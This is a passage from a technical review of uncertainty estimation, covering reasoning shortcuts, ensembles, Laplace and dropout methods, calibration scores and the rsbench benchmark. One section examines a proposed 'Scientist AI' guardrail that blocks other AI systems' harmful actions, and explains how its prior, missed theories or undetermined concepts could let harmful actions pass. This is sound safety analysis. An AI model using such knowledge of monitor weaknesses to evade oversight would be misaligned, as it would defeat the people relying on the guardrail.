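The rise is about a quarter of a small number, so it probably matters little in practice. It matters more for validation, because researchers often support a new uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows, and an estimate of mechanism-reducible uncertainty that does this is wrong.

### Why calibration tests miss it

Young argues, without proving a formal theorem, that a learner in this state passes every calibration test. In the two-region example, the learner gives each label in region 1 a 0.5 probability of being 1. Over many such problems, each with a fresh hidden bit, half of these labels will be 1. The stated probability matches the frequency, so recalibration would not change it.

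The claim depends on averaging over many problems. The hidden bit never changes within a single problem, so a tester who collected 100 labels from region 1 would find them all equal and would measure a gap of 0.5 between the learner's probability and the frequency. But the first label would have removed the uncertainty. A tester with access only to region 0 would see only coin flips, to which the learner correctly assigns a probability of 0.5.

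That tester would give the same score to a learner that also reports 0.5 in region 0 but is completely certain, without justification, about region 1. So a calibration test on the available outcomes can't distinguish justified uncertainty from unjustified confidence. For a neuro-symbolic predictor trained on actions, the available outcomes are the actions, which correct and confused extractors can predict equally well.

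### Testing for a fall

Since the epistemic term cannot fall when training data carry no information about the hidden variable, a clear fall is evidence that they do carry some. Young turns this into a statistical test. It estimates the epistemic term at a small and a large sample size, averaging over many simulated datasets, and rejects the hypothesis of unidentifiability if the drop exceeds a threshold. With $M$ competing hypotheses and $m$ simulated datasets at each size, the threshold is

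$$2 \log M \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of false rejections. For two hypotheses, 8,000 datasets and a rate of 5 per cent, the drop has to exceed 0.021.

Young compared samples of 2 and 24 points on two pairs of hypotheses about random curves. In the unidentifiable pair, the hypotheses differed only outside the range of the data. The measured change in uncertainty was zero to five decimal places, and the test rejected in 0 of 10 runs. In the identifiable pair, the hypotheses differed in how strongly the curve fluctuates everywhere, which the training points reveal. Uncertainty fell by 0.036 on average, and the test rejected in all 10 runs. The unidentifiable pair was an easy case because the prediction was made at 8, where uncertainty barely changes with sample size.

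A flat curve does not prove unidentifiability. The term may be falling too slowly to notice, as when only one example in a million is informative. It may also be flat because the hypotheses agree about the prediction in question. In Young's example, two hypotheses differ in how quickly the function being learned wiggles. Training data can distinguish them, but far from the data they make the same prediction, so the term is zero at every sample size. A rising curve does not prove unidentifiability either. Nearer to the data, the term for the same two hypotheses rises until there are about 12 training points and then falls.

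To prove that uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, one must know the competing hypotheses. For predictors with given rules, one can identify these before training by counting the label-preserving remappings. The test also requires the epistemic term, which Young could calculate because the simulations had a known prior. For an ordinary trained network, one would need a trustworthy estimate of that term, and Young shows separately that disagreement within an ensemble does not provide one.

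### A safety proposal built on posterior uncertainty

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this kind of uncertainty for safety. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. One component generates theories that explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by posterior probability. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

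They object to ordinary training because it can make a model put all its confidence in one of several equally good explanations. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, they want the guardrail to report the risk averaged over both. The result about prior odds supports them, because an exact posterior never drops a theory in favour of another that fits equally well, however much data arrives.

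The result does not guarantee that the reported risk will be high enough to act on. Bengio and colleagues use a prior that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. If the theory that predicts harm is 10 bits longer than its harmless rival, the harmless one is 1,024 times as probable, and the guardrail estimates the risk at about 0.1 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, it would allow the action, and more data of the same kind would never change the estimate. They argue in the proposal's favour that a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits and so gets very little weight. But the same penalty applies to a correct theory that predicts harm, which can also be long. A theory's length also depends on the language it is written in, and they describe the choice of language as an important question.

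Similar caution applies to the claim by Bengio and colleagues that more computing power makes the system more trustworthy. More computation reduces approximation error by bringing the answers closer to the exact posterior, but it does not help decide between theories that fit the data equally well. They themselves note that reducing the remaining uncertainty takes more data or more informative data.

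Concepts could be undetermined inside the Scientist AI as well. It is supposed to distinguish "this statement is true" from "somebody wrote this statement", but its training text directly shows only what people wrote. Bengio and colleagues want the system to treat truth as one hidden cause of the text, alongside others such as the author's intentions. They expect data from changed conditions and a preference for short theories to distinguish these causes. If one theory took the hidden cause to be truth and another took it to be common belief, and both gave all the text the same probability, the prior alone would determine how far "true" in the system's answers meant true rather than commonly believed.

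Under the proposal, the system would get different data by suggesting experiments for people to carry out, choosing those likely to discriminate between theories. If all the surviving theories make the same predictions about an experiment, its expected information is zero, so the system would not waste effort on more data of the same kind. Young's formula suggests amending the proposal so that, when the purpose is to decide whether a particular action is harmful, the system discounts information about differences between theories that do not affect the answer.

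Bengio and colleagues also describe a stricter guardrail, which raises a warning if an action would be harmful under any reasonable interpretation of the safety requirements. This resembles reporting the whole permitted region, and it depends less on the prior, because a 10-bit penalty no longer matters once an interpretation counts as reasonable. Someone still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and a broad standard could block many harmless actions.

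All of this assumes that the system has found the competing theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and concede that finding every theory is not guaranteed. They suggest at least including all the theories that human scientists have already proposed. A theory that the search misses contributes nothing to the average, so the guardrail's risk estimate would be low, just as if the evidence had ruled the theory out.

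## What ensembles and other common estimators report

Practitioners cannot average over every hypothesis as an exact Bayesian learner does, so they collect a manageable number of predictions for the same input and measure how much the predictions differ. Common ways to get these predictions are deep ensembles, dropout at prediction time and the Laplace approximation. The meaning of the differences depends on which hypotheses the predictions come from.

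### From several predictions to one number

Suppose a method gives $M$ predictions $q_1, \dots, q_M$ for one image, with average $\bar{q}$. The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

$$\hat{I} = H(\bar{q}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(q_m)$$

The first term, the entropy of the average prediction, is the total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, which users of the formula normally treat as aleatoric. The difference measures disagreement. With two predictions of the probability that an image contains a red light, the formula gives:

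| The two predictions | Average | Total uncertainty | Average individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

In a deep ensemble, each of the $M$ predictions comes from a separately trained network.

Dropout needs only one network. It is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Normally all units are on when the network makes predictions. To estimate uncertainty, one keeps switching units off at random during prediction and runs the same image through the network, say, 50 times. Each run uses a different selection of units and gives a slightly different prediction.

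The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network, with weights $\hat{w}$ that minimise the training objective. It approximates the posterior over weights by a normal distribution centred there:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat{w},\, A^{-1})$$

The matrix $A$ contains the second derivatives of the objective at $\hat{w}$, which measure how sharply the objective rises as the weights move away from $\hat{w}$. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. The next step is to draw sets of weights from this distribution and compare their predictions. A network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries, so in practice people simplify $A$, for instance by treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

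### Which readings each method can reach

The members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights, so one driving network can output "red light" for both hazards while another outputs "pedestrian" for both. The ensemble may still lack one of these two kinds of network if training nearly always produces the other, as in the experiments on simplicity bias.

Dropout and the Laplace approximation explore only variations of the solution that training happened to find. If that solution outputs "red light" for both hazards, neither method searches for a distant set of weights that outputs "pedestrian".

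The Laplace approximation can still detect some of the ambiguity nearby. Suppose the network's log-odds for "red light" over "pedestrian" are 4, a probability of 0.98. The labels do not constrain these log-odds, so the method may rightly treat them as very uncertain. If their distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average probability of "red light" is about 0.97, and with a standard deviation of 4 it is about 0.8. But the average stays above 0.5 however wide the distribution is, because the distribution is centred on the learned reading.

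Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement is lost when networks share part of their training. They trained small language models together up to some point, then continued with separate copies that saw the remaining text in different orders. If the copies shared a fraction $s$ of their training, the fraction of an independent ensemble's disagreement that they lost was roughly

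$$0.857 \, s^{0.445}$$

Separating ensemble members halfway through training therefore loses about 63 per cent of their disagreement. By extrapolation, separating them with a tenth of the training left would lose about 82 per cent.

They also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights on top of a fixed network. Separately trained LoRA versions of a partly trained network disagreed a quarter to half as much as copies in which all the weights continued to train from the same point. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues see this as a likely limitation of any method that explores only the area around one solution. They infer this from networks that share their earlier training, so it supports the concern about dropout and the Laplace approximation only indirectly.

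### When every network learns the same hedge

Even networks trained entirely separately can agree when the true epistemic uncertainty is large. Young proves this for networks trained on many simulated problems to predict an answer from each problem's data. In the noisy version of the two-region example, the data contain no information about the hidden bit, so the best prediction in region 1 is 0.5.

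The theorem assumes that a single prediction minimises the average loss, that the networks can represent it, and that training converges to it. Every ensemble member then reaches the same prediction, so any continuous, bounded measure of disagreement that is zero when all members agree must fall to zero, however many members there are. The true epistemic term doesn't change, because it depends only on the problem.

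Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. Disagreement among the networks was 0.231 early in training and fell to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training. The true epistemic term was 0.3681 throughout. The early figure was closer to the true value only by accident, since it came from the random starting weights.

If an ensemble sampled the posterior faithfully, half its networks would predict 0.1 and half would predict 0.9, as in the first row of the table, and its disagreement would be about 0.37. But training penalises both predictions. Over many problems, a network that always predicts 0.9 has an average loss of 1.20, compared with 0.69 for one that always predicts 0.5. Better training therefore removes the differences that would have revealed the epistemic uncertainty.

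The total uncertainty can still be right when its split into aleatoric and epistemic parts is wrong. The trained ensemble's average prediction is 0.5, which has the correct entropy of 0.69, but the formula attributes all of it to chance, when only 0.33 is aleatoric and 0.37 is epistemic. This error would not affect a system that asks for human help whenever total uncertainty is high, but a system that requests labels where its networks disagree would never request one in region 1, the only place where labels would help.

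Shortcut awareness likewise depends on total uncertainty. If every member of an ensemble weighted all 27 driving remappings equally, the members would never disagree, yet users could still tell from their output which concepts to distrust. The theorem does not imply that networks trained only on labels will converge to this equal weighting, because many ways of dividing probability among the concepts achieve the same loss. It would apply if an extra term in the objective made one division the best.

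### When disagreement comes from the starting weights

Young's second theorem covers the opposite case, in which many solutions fit the training data exactly. It concerns linear predictors $f(x) = x^\top w$ with more weights than training examples and labels without noise. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$ and follows the gradient until it fits every example. The variance of the members' predictions for a new input $x_\star$ is then

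$$\alpha^2 \,\lVert P_N x_\star \rVert^2$$

where $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the new input at right angles to all the training inputs. Training changes the weights only along the training inputs, so in every other direction the random starting weights remain as they were.

The cow example shows this with two weights. Let the first feature be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the second 1 for grass and −1 for sand. A cow on grass is (1, 1), with the label 1, and a camel on sand is (−1, −1), with the label −1. Fitting both examples requires only that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The animal rule, with weights (1, 0), satisfies this. So do the background rule, with weights (0, 1), and infinitely many combinations of the two.

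Suppose a member starts from the weights $(a, b)$. Training changes both by the same amount, so their difference remains $a - b$. For a cow on sand, which is $(1, -1)$, the member predicts $w_1 - w_2 = a - b$. The prediction therefore depends only on the random initial weights, and its variance across members is $2\alpha^2$.

A Bayesian learner whose prior gives each weight a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\tau$ has a variance of $2\tau^2$ for the same photograph. With $\tau = 1$, this exact variance is 2. An ensemble with $\alpha = 0.1$ reports 0.02, one with $\alpha = 1$ reports 2, and one with $\alpha = 3$ reports 18. In general, the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the exact one, and training on more photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand will not correct it.

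However, all the members predict exactly 1 for a cow on grass, whatever the value of $\alpha$. They therefore disagree only where the data leave the prediction undetermined, even when the size of the disagreement is arbitrary. The same holds for any linear problem in which the prior treats all the weights alike. The ensemble's variance is then proportional to the exact variance, so ranking inputs by disagreement would put them in the correct order. This result is more favourable to ensembles than Young's general conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure. It cannot be assumed to hold for deep networks, where the easiest feature to learn can determine every member's prediction.

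In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, ensembles of 256 members matched Young's formula with a median error of 1.9 per cent. Their variance equalled the exact Bayesian variance only when the starting scale matched the prior's. Young notes that Osband and colleagues had already made use of this dependence on the starting scale. If the starting weights come from the prior and training keeps each member suitably tied to them, the members become samples from the posterior. Ordinary ensembles meet neither condition and also stop training early, so Young places them somewhere between the two theorems, neither of which determines how wrong a particular ensemble will be.

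### Undetermined weights in a known function

A network's weights can remain uncertain even when the data determine every prediction it makes. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analysed this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

One source of this uncertainty is the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units together with their weights leaves the output the same, so a network with five different units has 5! = 120 equivalent arrangements. If the network has exactly as many units as it needs, the posterior stays spread equally over all the arrangements even with unlimited data.

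Spare units also let the weights vary continuously without changing the network's output. Suppose the true function is $4\max(x, 0)$, which a single unit can compute with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2. With a second unit available, the network can instead use weights of 1 and 1 for one unit and √3 and √3 for the other. The first unit then contributes $\max(x, 0)$ and the second $3\max(x, 0)$, so the output is the same. The sum of the squared weights is still 8, so the usual penalty on large weights favours neither version. Any other division of the 4 between the two units can work the same way, and in this example Rügamer's formula makes every division equally probable, however much data there is.

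Rügamer confirmed the first effect on simulated data with 64 to 16,384 examples. As the sample grew, the network's predictions converged to the true function, but the total variance of its weights stayed constant. The variance within a single arrangement of the units vanished.

Uncertainty about concepts is different because it changes something that people use. Networks that differ only in how their hidden units are arranged or split give every image the same concept probabilities, so an ambulance could reuse any of them with the same result. Networks that have learned different reasoning shortcuts give the same actions but different concepts. Neither kind of difference affects the predicted actions, so measuring disagreement about actions would reveal neither. Measuring disagreement about concepts is unaffected by weight differences that leave the concepts unchanged, and it can detect the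 shortcuts, provided that the rules fix what each concept output means.

Measuring distances between weights would confuse the two, which causes practical problems elsewhere. In one of Rügamer's experiments, a network had to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and uncertainty from equivalent weights distorted the estimates of which weights mattered. As a result, the network changed those weights too little.

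Rügamer also showed that a sampler that moves through the weights in small, smooth steps almost surely stays within one arrangement of the units. This loses nothing because the other arrangements compute the same function. The proof does not cover whether a sampler would also stay within one reading of the concepts, which would make it miss the other readings.

### Does disagreement add anything?

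Deep ensembles became popular partly because their members disagree more on unfamiliar images, which seemed to provide a warning signal that single networks lack. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They trained ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on a dataset of small photographs and three on a larger dataset.

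The ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but the individual networks were also less sure about those images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally unsure on average, the disagreement was almost the same, with differences of at most a few percentage points, some of them not statistically significant. In their comparison, exact Bayesian inference still gave more variance on unfamiliar data after a similar adjustment, so they cautioned against treating ensemble members as samples from the true posterior.

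They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of about the same overall quality. Both improved on a single small network, largely on the same images. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement among the networks therefore seemed to indicate mainly where a bigger model would do better. These classifiers were small by current standards, and a bigger model can learn to predict their labels, unlike concepts that the data leave undetermined.

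### How much language-model ensembles reveal

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what disagreement reveals in language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Some of a model's average loss is irreducible, because a text can continue in several ways. If the model is calibrated, the rest of the loss equals the information in the preceding text that the model fails to use in its predictions. The researchers count this as epistemic uncertainty. It can be large even in a calibrated model, since a model that always predicts each token's overall frequency is calibrated.

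They then divide the average member's epistemic loss in two:

$$\underbrace{\bar{L} - E}_{\text{average member}} = \underbrace{\bar{L} - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ is the irreducible loss. The visible part is the improvement from combining the members. If we average the members' log probabilities and rescale them to form the combined prediction, this improvement measures how far the members differ from that prediction, and is zero when they all agree. The invisible part is the error that remains after combining them, including errors they share because of their limited size, common training data or similar training.

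The visible part is a small share of epistemic loss. For the Delphi family of models, the fitted curves imply a share of about 9 per cent at 0.45 billion parameters and 12 per cent at 9.7 billion. Across the public models, the share ranges from roughly 9 to 20 per cent. The highest figures come from pairs of Qwen models from different generations, which differ in more than their random seeds.

Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. For Delphi, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the visible part by about 37 per cent and the invisible part by about 53 per cent. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues project a visible share of 13 to 33 per cent, depending on the model family, so at least two thirds of the epistemic loss would still not appear as disagreement.

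These shares depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. The best-fitting estimate was 0.317 nats per byte of text. If the true value were below about 0.14, the visible share would fall with size in every public family. The decline in disagreement doesn't depend on this estimate.

Disagreement still helped predict where the models were wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and tried to predict the smaller models' errors in individual contexts. At the largest sizes tested in four public model families, disagreement explained 27 to 54 per cent of the variation in those errors, while the entropy of a single model explained 10 to 27 per cent. For the researchers' own, much smaller models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. The stronger model may share some of the smaller models' errors, which this test would miss.

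Penalizing similar predictions increased disagreement at every model size, but it also made the individual ensemble members worse, which largely cancelled the benefit of combining them. Most ordinary ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same total budget, as expected from Abe and colleagues' results, though the gap generally narrowed with size.

None of these percentages applies to undetermined concepts, because the study divides up prediction errors that held-out text can reveal. If a car brakes correctly but outputs "red light" for every pedestrian, the visible and invisible parts of its label loss would both be zero.

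## Benchmarks, scores and the right amount of uncertainty

Testing whether a predictor is unsure about the right concepts requires a task whose labels leave some concepts undetermined, and a record of the true concepts. It also requires deciding how unsure the predictor should be, which is harder than finding the tasks.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, collected eight such tasks under the name rsbench:

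| Task | Input | Label | Typical confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | Two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 | Their sum | Errors that cancel in the sum |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | Two even digits or two odd ones | Their sum | Errors that cancel in the sum |
| MNMath | Several digits | Results of a set of equations | Exchanging 3 and 4 |
| MNLogic | A row of zeros and ones | Whether a logical formula holds | Exchanging 0 and 1 |
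| Kand-Logic | Images of coloured shapes | Whether the images share a pattern | Colour for shape |
| CLE4EVR | A rendered scene of 3D objects | Whether two objects match in colour and shape | Blue cones for red pyramids |
| BDD-OIA | A dashcam photograph | Safe driving actions | Pedestrians for red lights |
| SDD-OIA | A rendered traffic scene | Safe driving actions | Pedestrians for red lights |

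### What each task can reveal

MNIST-Half is useful because it mixes determined and undetermined digits. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 determines how a network reads two zeros, since no other digits add up to 0. Suppose the other training pairs are 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that reads both images at once can swap the 0 and the 1, so only the pair of zeros has a single possible reading. If one network reads each digit separately, the 1 is determined too, but the 2 can have any value from 0 to 5, as long as the values of the 3 and the 4 change to keep the sums correct. A shortcut-aware predictor would be confident about zeros and unsure about twos, threes and fours.

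MNIST-Even-Odd has no training pairs that mix even and odd digits, so testers can use mixed pairs to see whether the learned concepts carry over. Models trained on it severely confuse the concepts. In the benchmark paper, DeepProbLog had an F1 score (from 0 to 1) of 0.94 on labels but 0.06 on concepts.

Each Kand-Logic image contains three shapes, each a square, triangle or circle in red, blue or yellow. Under the default rule, the answer depends on whether all the images have the same number of matching colours, or the same number of matching shapes. Renaming the three colours (6 ways), renaming the three shapes (6 ways) and exchanging the roles of colour and shape (2 ways) all leave every answer unchanged. That gives 72 remappings, including the correct one, even if the training set covers every possible image. No shape or colour is determined in any image, so the task can reveal overconfidence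 but has no concepts that a predictor should be sure about.

BDD-OIA has 16,082 real photographs for training, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four actions. Its size and subject make it the most realistic test here, but researchers cannot generate new scenes for it and the theory's assumptions do not hold for it exactly, so they cannot be certain which concepts are undetermined in a given photograph. SDD-OIA uses computer-generated scenes instead. Its generator picks an action, then a set of concepts that entails the action, and then draws the scene, so the true concepts are known without annotation.

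The generator also supplies an ambulance test, in which DeepProbLog's label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 under the emergency rules and an ordinary neural network's fell from 0.93 to 0.47. The size of the fall is a poor guide to concept quality. A network built on CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, had the lowest concept score of the five models tested (0.43), but its label score fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract that network's concepts after training with a method they describe as not always reliable, so their true quality is uncertain.

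### Scoring needs the hidden concepts

Testers compare a predictor's concepts with annotations it never saw in training. A company that uses the predictor on its own data usually has no such annotations, so its best evidence is how the same method performed on tasks that did have them.

Besides F1, rsbench provides confusion matrices, which show how often each true concept becomes each predicted one, and a measure called concept collapse. If $m$ concept values occur among the true and predicted ones, and the model uses $p$ of them, then

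$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

The parity shortcut, which uses two of the ten digit values, therefore has a collapse of 0.8. Collapse detects only merging. A car that swaps pedestrians and red lights uses all its concepts and has a collapse of 0, and Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.00 on Kand-Logic with a concept F1 of 0.35. A value also counts as used if the model predicts it even once. More importantly here, F1, confusion matrices and collapse all measure which concept a model chooses, not how confident it is.

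rsbench also includes a program, countrss, that counts label-preserving remappings before anyone trains a model. It writes the possible remappings as a table of zeros and ones, states as logical constraints that every training label must stay correct, and passes the problem to software that counts solutions. It works for every task in the suite except BDD-OIA, though for the harder tasks the count is approximate.

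For three bits, with all eight combinations in the training set, countrss finds 6 remappings if the label is "all three are 1" and 24 if the label is the parity of the bits, including the correct reading in each case. These totals match a count that assumes each learned bit depends on a different true bit. Under that assumption, the "all three" rule allows only reordering the bits, in 3! = 6 ways. Parity also allows flipping any two bits, which multiplies the total by 4.

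Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that parity is the more ambiguous rule, but this depends on that restriction. For a network that can learn any mapping, the formula for unrestricted remappings gives $7^7$, or 823,543, for "all three are 1" and $4^4 \times 4^4$, or 65,536, for parity. A count also does not show where a predictor should be unsure. Finding that out requires listing the remappings and working out the confusion sets. Under the restriction, for example, reordering does not change an image of three ones, so the "all three are 1" rule determines every bit of that image, while parity determines no bit of any image.

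### Equal probability as the target

The usual target is equal probability for every member of the confusion set. Marconato and colleagues derived it in their 2024 paper by looking for the most uncertain extractor among those that still get the labels right. With $\Theta^*$ for the settings of the network that achieve high label accuracy, $G$ for the true concepts and $C$ for the learned ones, the aim is

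$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta^*} H\bigl(p_\theta(C \mid G)\bigr)$$

Entropy is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely, so the solution splits the probability evenly.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) derives the same target from symmetry. The rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light" gives the same answer if we swap any of the three scenes that mean "stop" (pedestrian only, red light only, both). If nothing else distinguishes the three, swapping them should not change a predictor's probabilities either, which is only possible if each scene has probability 1/3.

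Two of the three scenes contain a pedestrian and two contain a red light, so the target probability for each is 2/3 in every "stop" scene. Suppose that 80 per cent of "stop" scenes show only a red light, 10 per cent only a pedestrian and 10 per cent both. A pedestrian is then present in 20 per cent of them and a red light in 90 per cent, so the target is far too high for the pedestrian and too low for the red light.

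The right amount of uncertainty also depends on the vocabulary, even when the images and labels stay the same. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and an engineer replaces the concept "pedestrian" with "adult" and "child". The three yes-or-no concepts now have seven combinations that mean "stop", and six of them include a person. If all the combinations are equally likely, the probability of some pedestrian rises from 2/3 to 6/7, and that of a red light falls from 2/3 to 4/7. Adding a third category of pedestrian, say "cyclist on foot", would raise the probability of some pedestrian to 14/15.

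The right amount of uncertainty also depends on the assumed architecture. If the network can only swap pedestrians and red lights, it still identifies both in a scene that contains both. The target probability for "pedestrian" is then 1/2 in scenes with one of the two hazards and 1 in scenes with both.

Statisticians have long made a similar objection to "non-informative" priors, which are meant to express ignorance. An even split over one list of possibilities is an uneven split over another, so it cannot represent pure ignorance. The same objection applies to the symmetry argument, because someone has to choose the list before there is any symmetry. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf also acknowledge that if the data contain weak evidence for one reading, the correct probabilities are uneven, and an exactly even split discards that evidence.

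Equal probability is still a reasonable choice for someone who accepts the list and knows nothing about the frequencies. On the three "stop" scenes, its log loss is log 3, or 1.10, whatever the frequencies are. A predictor that assigned 0.8 to "red light only" and 0.1 to each of the others would have an average loss of 0.64 if those were the real frequencies. If "pedestrian only" had the 80 per cent frequency instead, the same predictor's average loss would be 2.09. The even split gives the smallest worst-case loss, but its probabilities are wrong for most real roads.

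### Where calibration error misleads

A predictor that follows the equal-probability target does badly on the expected calibration error (ECE) for "pedestrian". On "stop" images with the frequencies above, it predicts a pedestrian with confidence 0.67 and is right 20 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.47. If testers score the whole scene instead of the single concept, the result depends on a detail of the software. All three scenes have a probability of 1/3, and the program has to pick one as the prediction:

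| How the program breaks the tie | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Always "red light only" | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Always "pedestrian only" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Always "both" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| At random | 0.33 | 0 |

When options tie, many programs pick whichever comes first in the list, so reordering the list can double the ECE of an unchanged model. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf avoid this by giving a tie among $k$ options a score of $1/k$ if the true option is one of them, which is the average score from picking among them at random. But this is too forgiving, because an even split then has an ECE of 0 whatever the real frequencies are, and even if it covers more options than it should.

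They measured the second effect on images of single digits from 0 to 5, with one label for 0, another for 1 and 2, and a third for 3, 4 and 5, so the labels determine only the 0. Their method averages a trained model's output over the permutations that preserve the label. When they wrongly allowed 0 to swap with 1 and 2, the ECE on the undetermined digits was 0.009, slightly better than the 0.013 they got with the correct permutations. Accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 0.997 to 0.373, but its ECE rose only to 0.055 because the model's confidence fell too. The error did show up in label accuracy, which dropped from 0.996 to 0.835.

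A model that has learned nothing can score almost as well on concept ECE as one that has learned the task. In another experiment, the label was whether two digits differ in parity. A model trained with one method gave each parity a probability of 0.5 for every image. Its label accuracy was 0.501, no better than guessing, but its concept ECE was 0.016. A model that predicted 97 per cent of the labels correctly and was properly unsure about the parities had a concept ECE of 0.013.

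More generally, a model can get an ECE of 0 by ignoring the image and always reporting how common the concept is. If one image in ten shows a pedestrian, a model that always gives a probability of 0.1 is predicting "no pedestrian" with confidence 0.9, and it is right 90 per cent of the time.

### Measuring separation directly

Shortcut awareness requires confidence to be lower on undetermined concepts than on determined ones. The area under the ROC curve measures this directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prediction of a determined concept has higher confidence than a randomly chosen prediction of an undetermined one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does not help separate them at all.

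In an example set of 100 test images, 50 show a clear road, 40 only a red light, 5 only a pedestrian and 5 both. The concept "pedestrian" is determined in the clear-road images and undetermined in the others. Confidence here is the higher of the two probabilities the extractor assigns to "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

| Extractor | P(pedestrian) on clear roads | P(pedestrian) in "stop" scenes | ECE | Separation |
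|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 if present, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Red light only" for every "stop" scene | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Constant base rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal probability | 0 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 1 |
| True frequencies | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The equal-probability extractor has the worst ECE of the five and the constant guess ties for best, but separation reverses that order. The correct extractor has a separation of only 0.5 because its confidence about pedestrians has no basis in the training data, and another training run could have produced the second row with the same confidence. Users would still prefer the correct extractor, so concept accuracy belongs in the results too.

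Separation depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model with confidence 0.99 on determined concepts and 0.98 on undetermined ones would also get a perfect score of 1. Reporting the average confidence in each group would show how small the difference is. Where confusion sets vary in size, one could also check whether uncertainty grows with their size.

Computing separation sometimes requires no concept annotations. For an unrestricted driving network, the label already shows which group an image belongs to, because "go" determines the concept and "stop" does not, so a company could compute separation on its own images. For a network that reads digits separately, whether a concept is determined depends on the true digit, so testers need to know the digits. Separation is undefined for a task like Kand-Logic, where every concept is undetermined.

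### Credal sets

The equal-probability target is a problem because it requires naming a single number. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually including every mixture of its members. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) describe how to get one by starting with a set of priors, updating each on the data, and keeping all the results.

In the driving example, if we allow every prior over the label-preserving remappings, the probability of "pedestrian" is exactly 0 on a clear road and can be anything from 0 to 1 in a "stop" scene. Splitting pedestrians into adults and children leaves the range for "some pedestrian" unchanged. An engineer with outside knowledge can narrow that range, for instance to between 0.1 and 0.4.

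Summarising such a set in one number reintroduces some of the earlier problems. The traditional measure for a plain list of possibilities is the logarithm of its length, which is log 3, or 1.10, for the three "stop" scenes, but log 7, or 1.95, after the split into adults and children. For narrower sets, Shaker and Hüllermeier list two ways to divide the total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, which can give different results. Both use the highest entropy in the set as the total, which is 0.67 for the range from 0.1 to 0.4. One method uses the lowest entropy in the set (0.33) as the aleatoric part, which leaves 0.35 as epistemic. The other uses a generalisation of the logarithm of the list's length to calculate the epistemic part, which is 0.21 and leaves 0.47 as aleatoric.

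A range from 0 to 1 is accurate, but it gives an ambulance little guidance beyond assuming the worst. In practice, a set built from an ensemble's members can also be too narrow, because it leaves out any reading that no member learned.

### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction also replaces a single answer with a set of answers, but it uses examples with known answers to decide how large the set must be. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies it to concepts and labels together.

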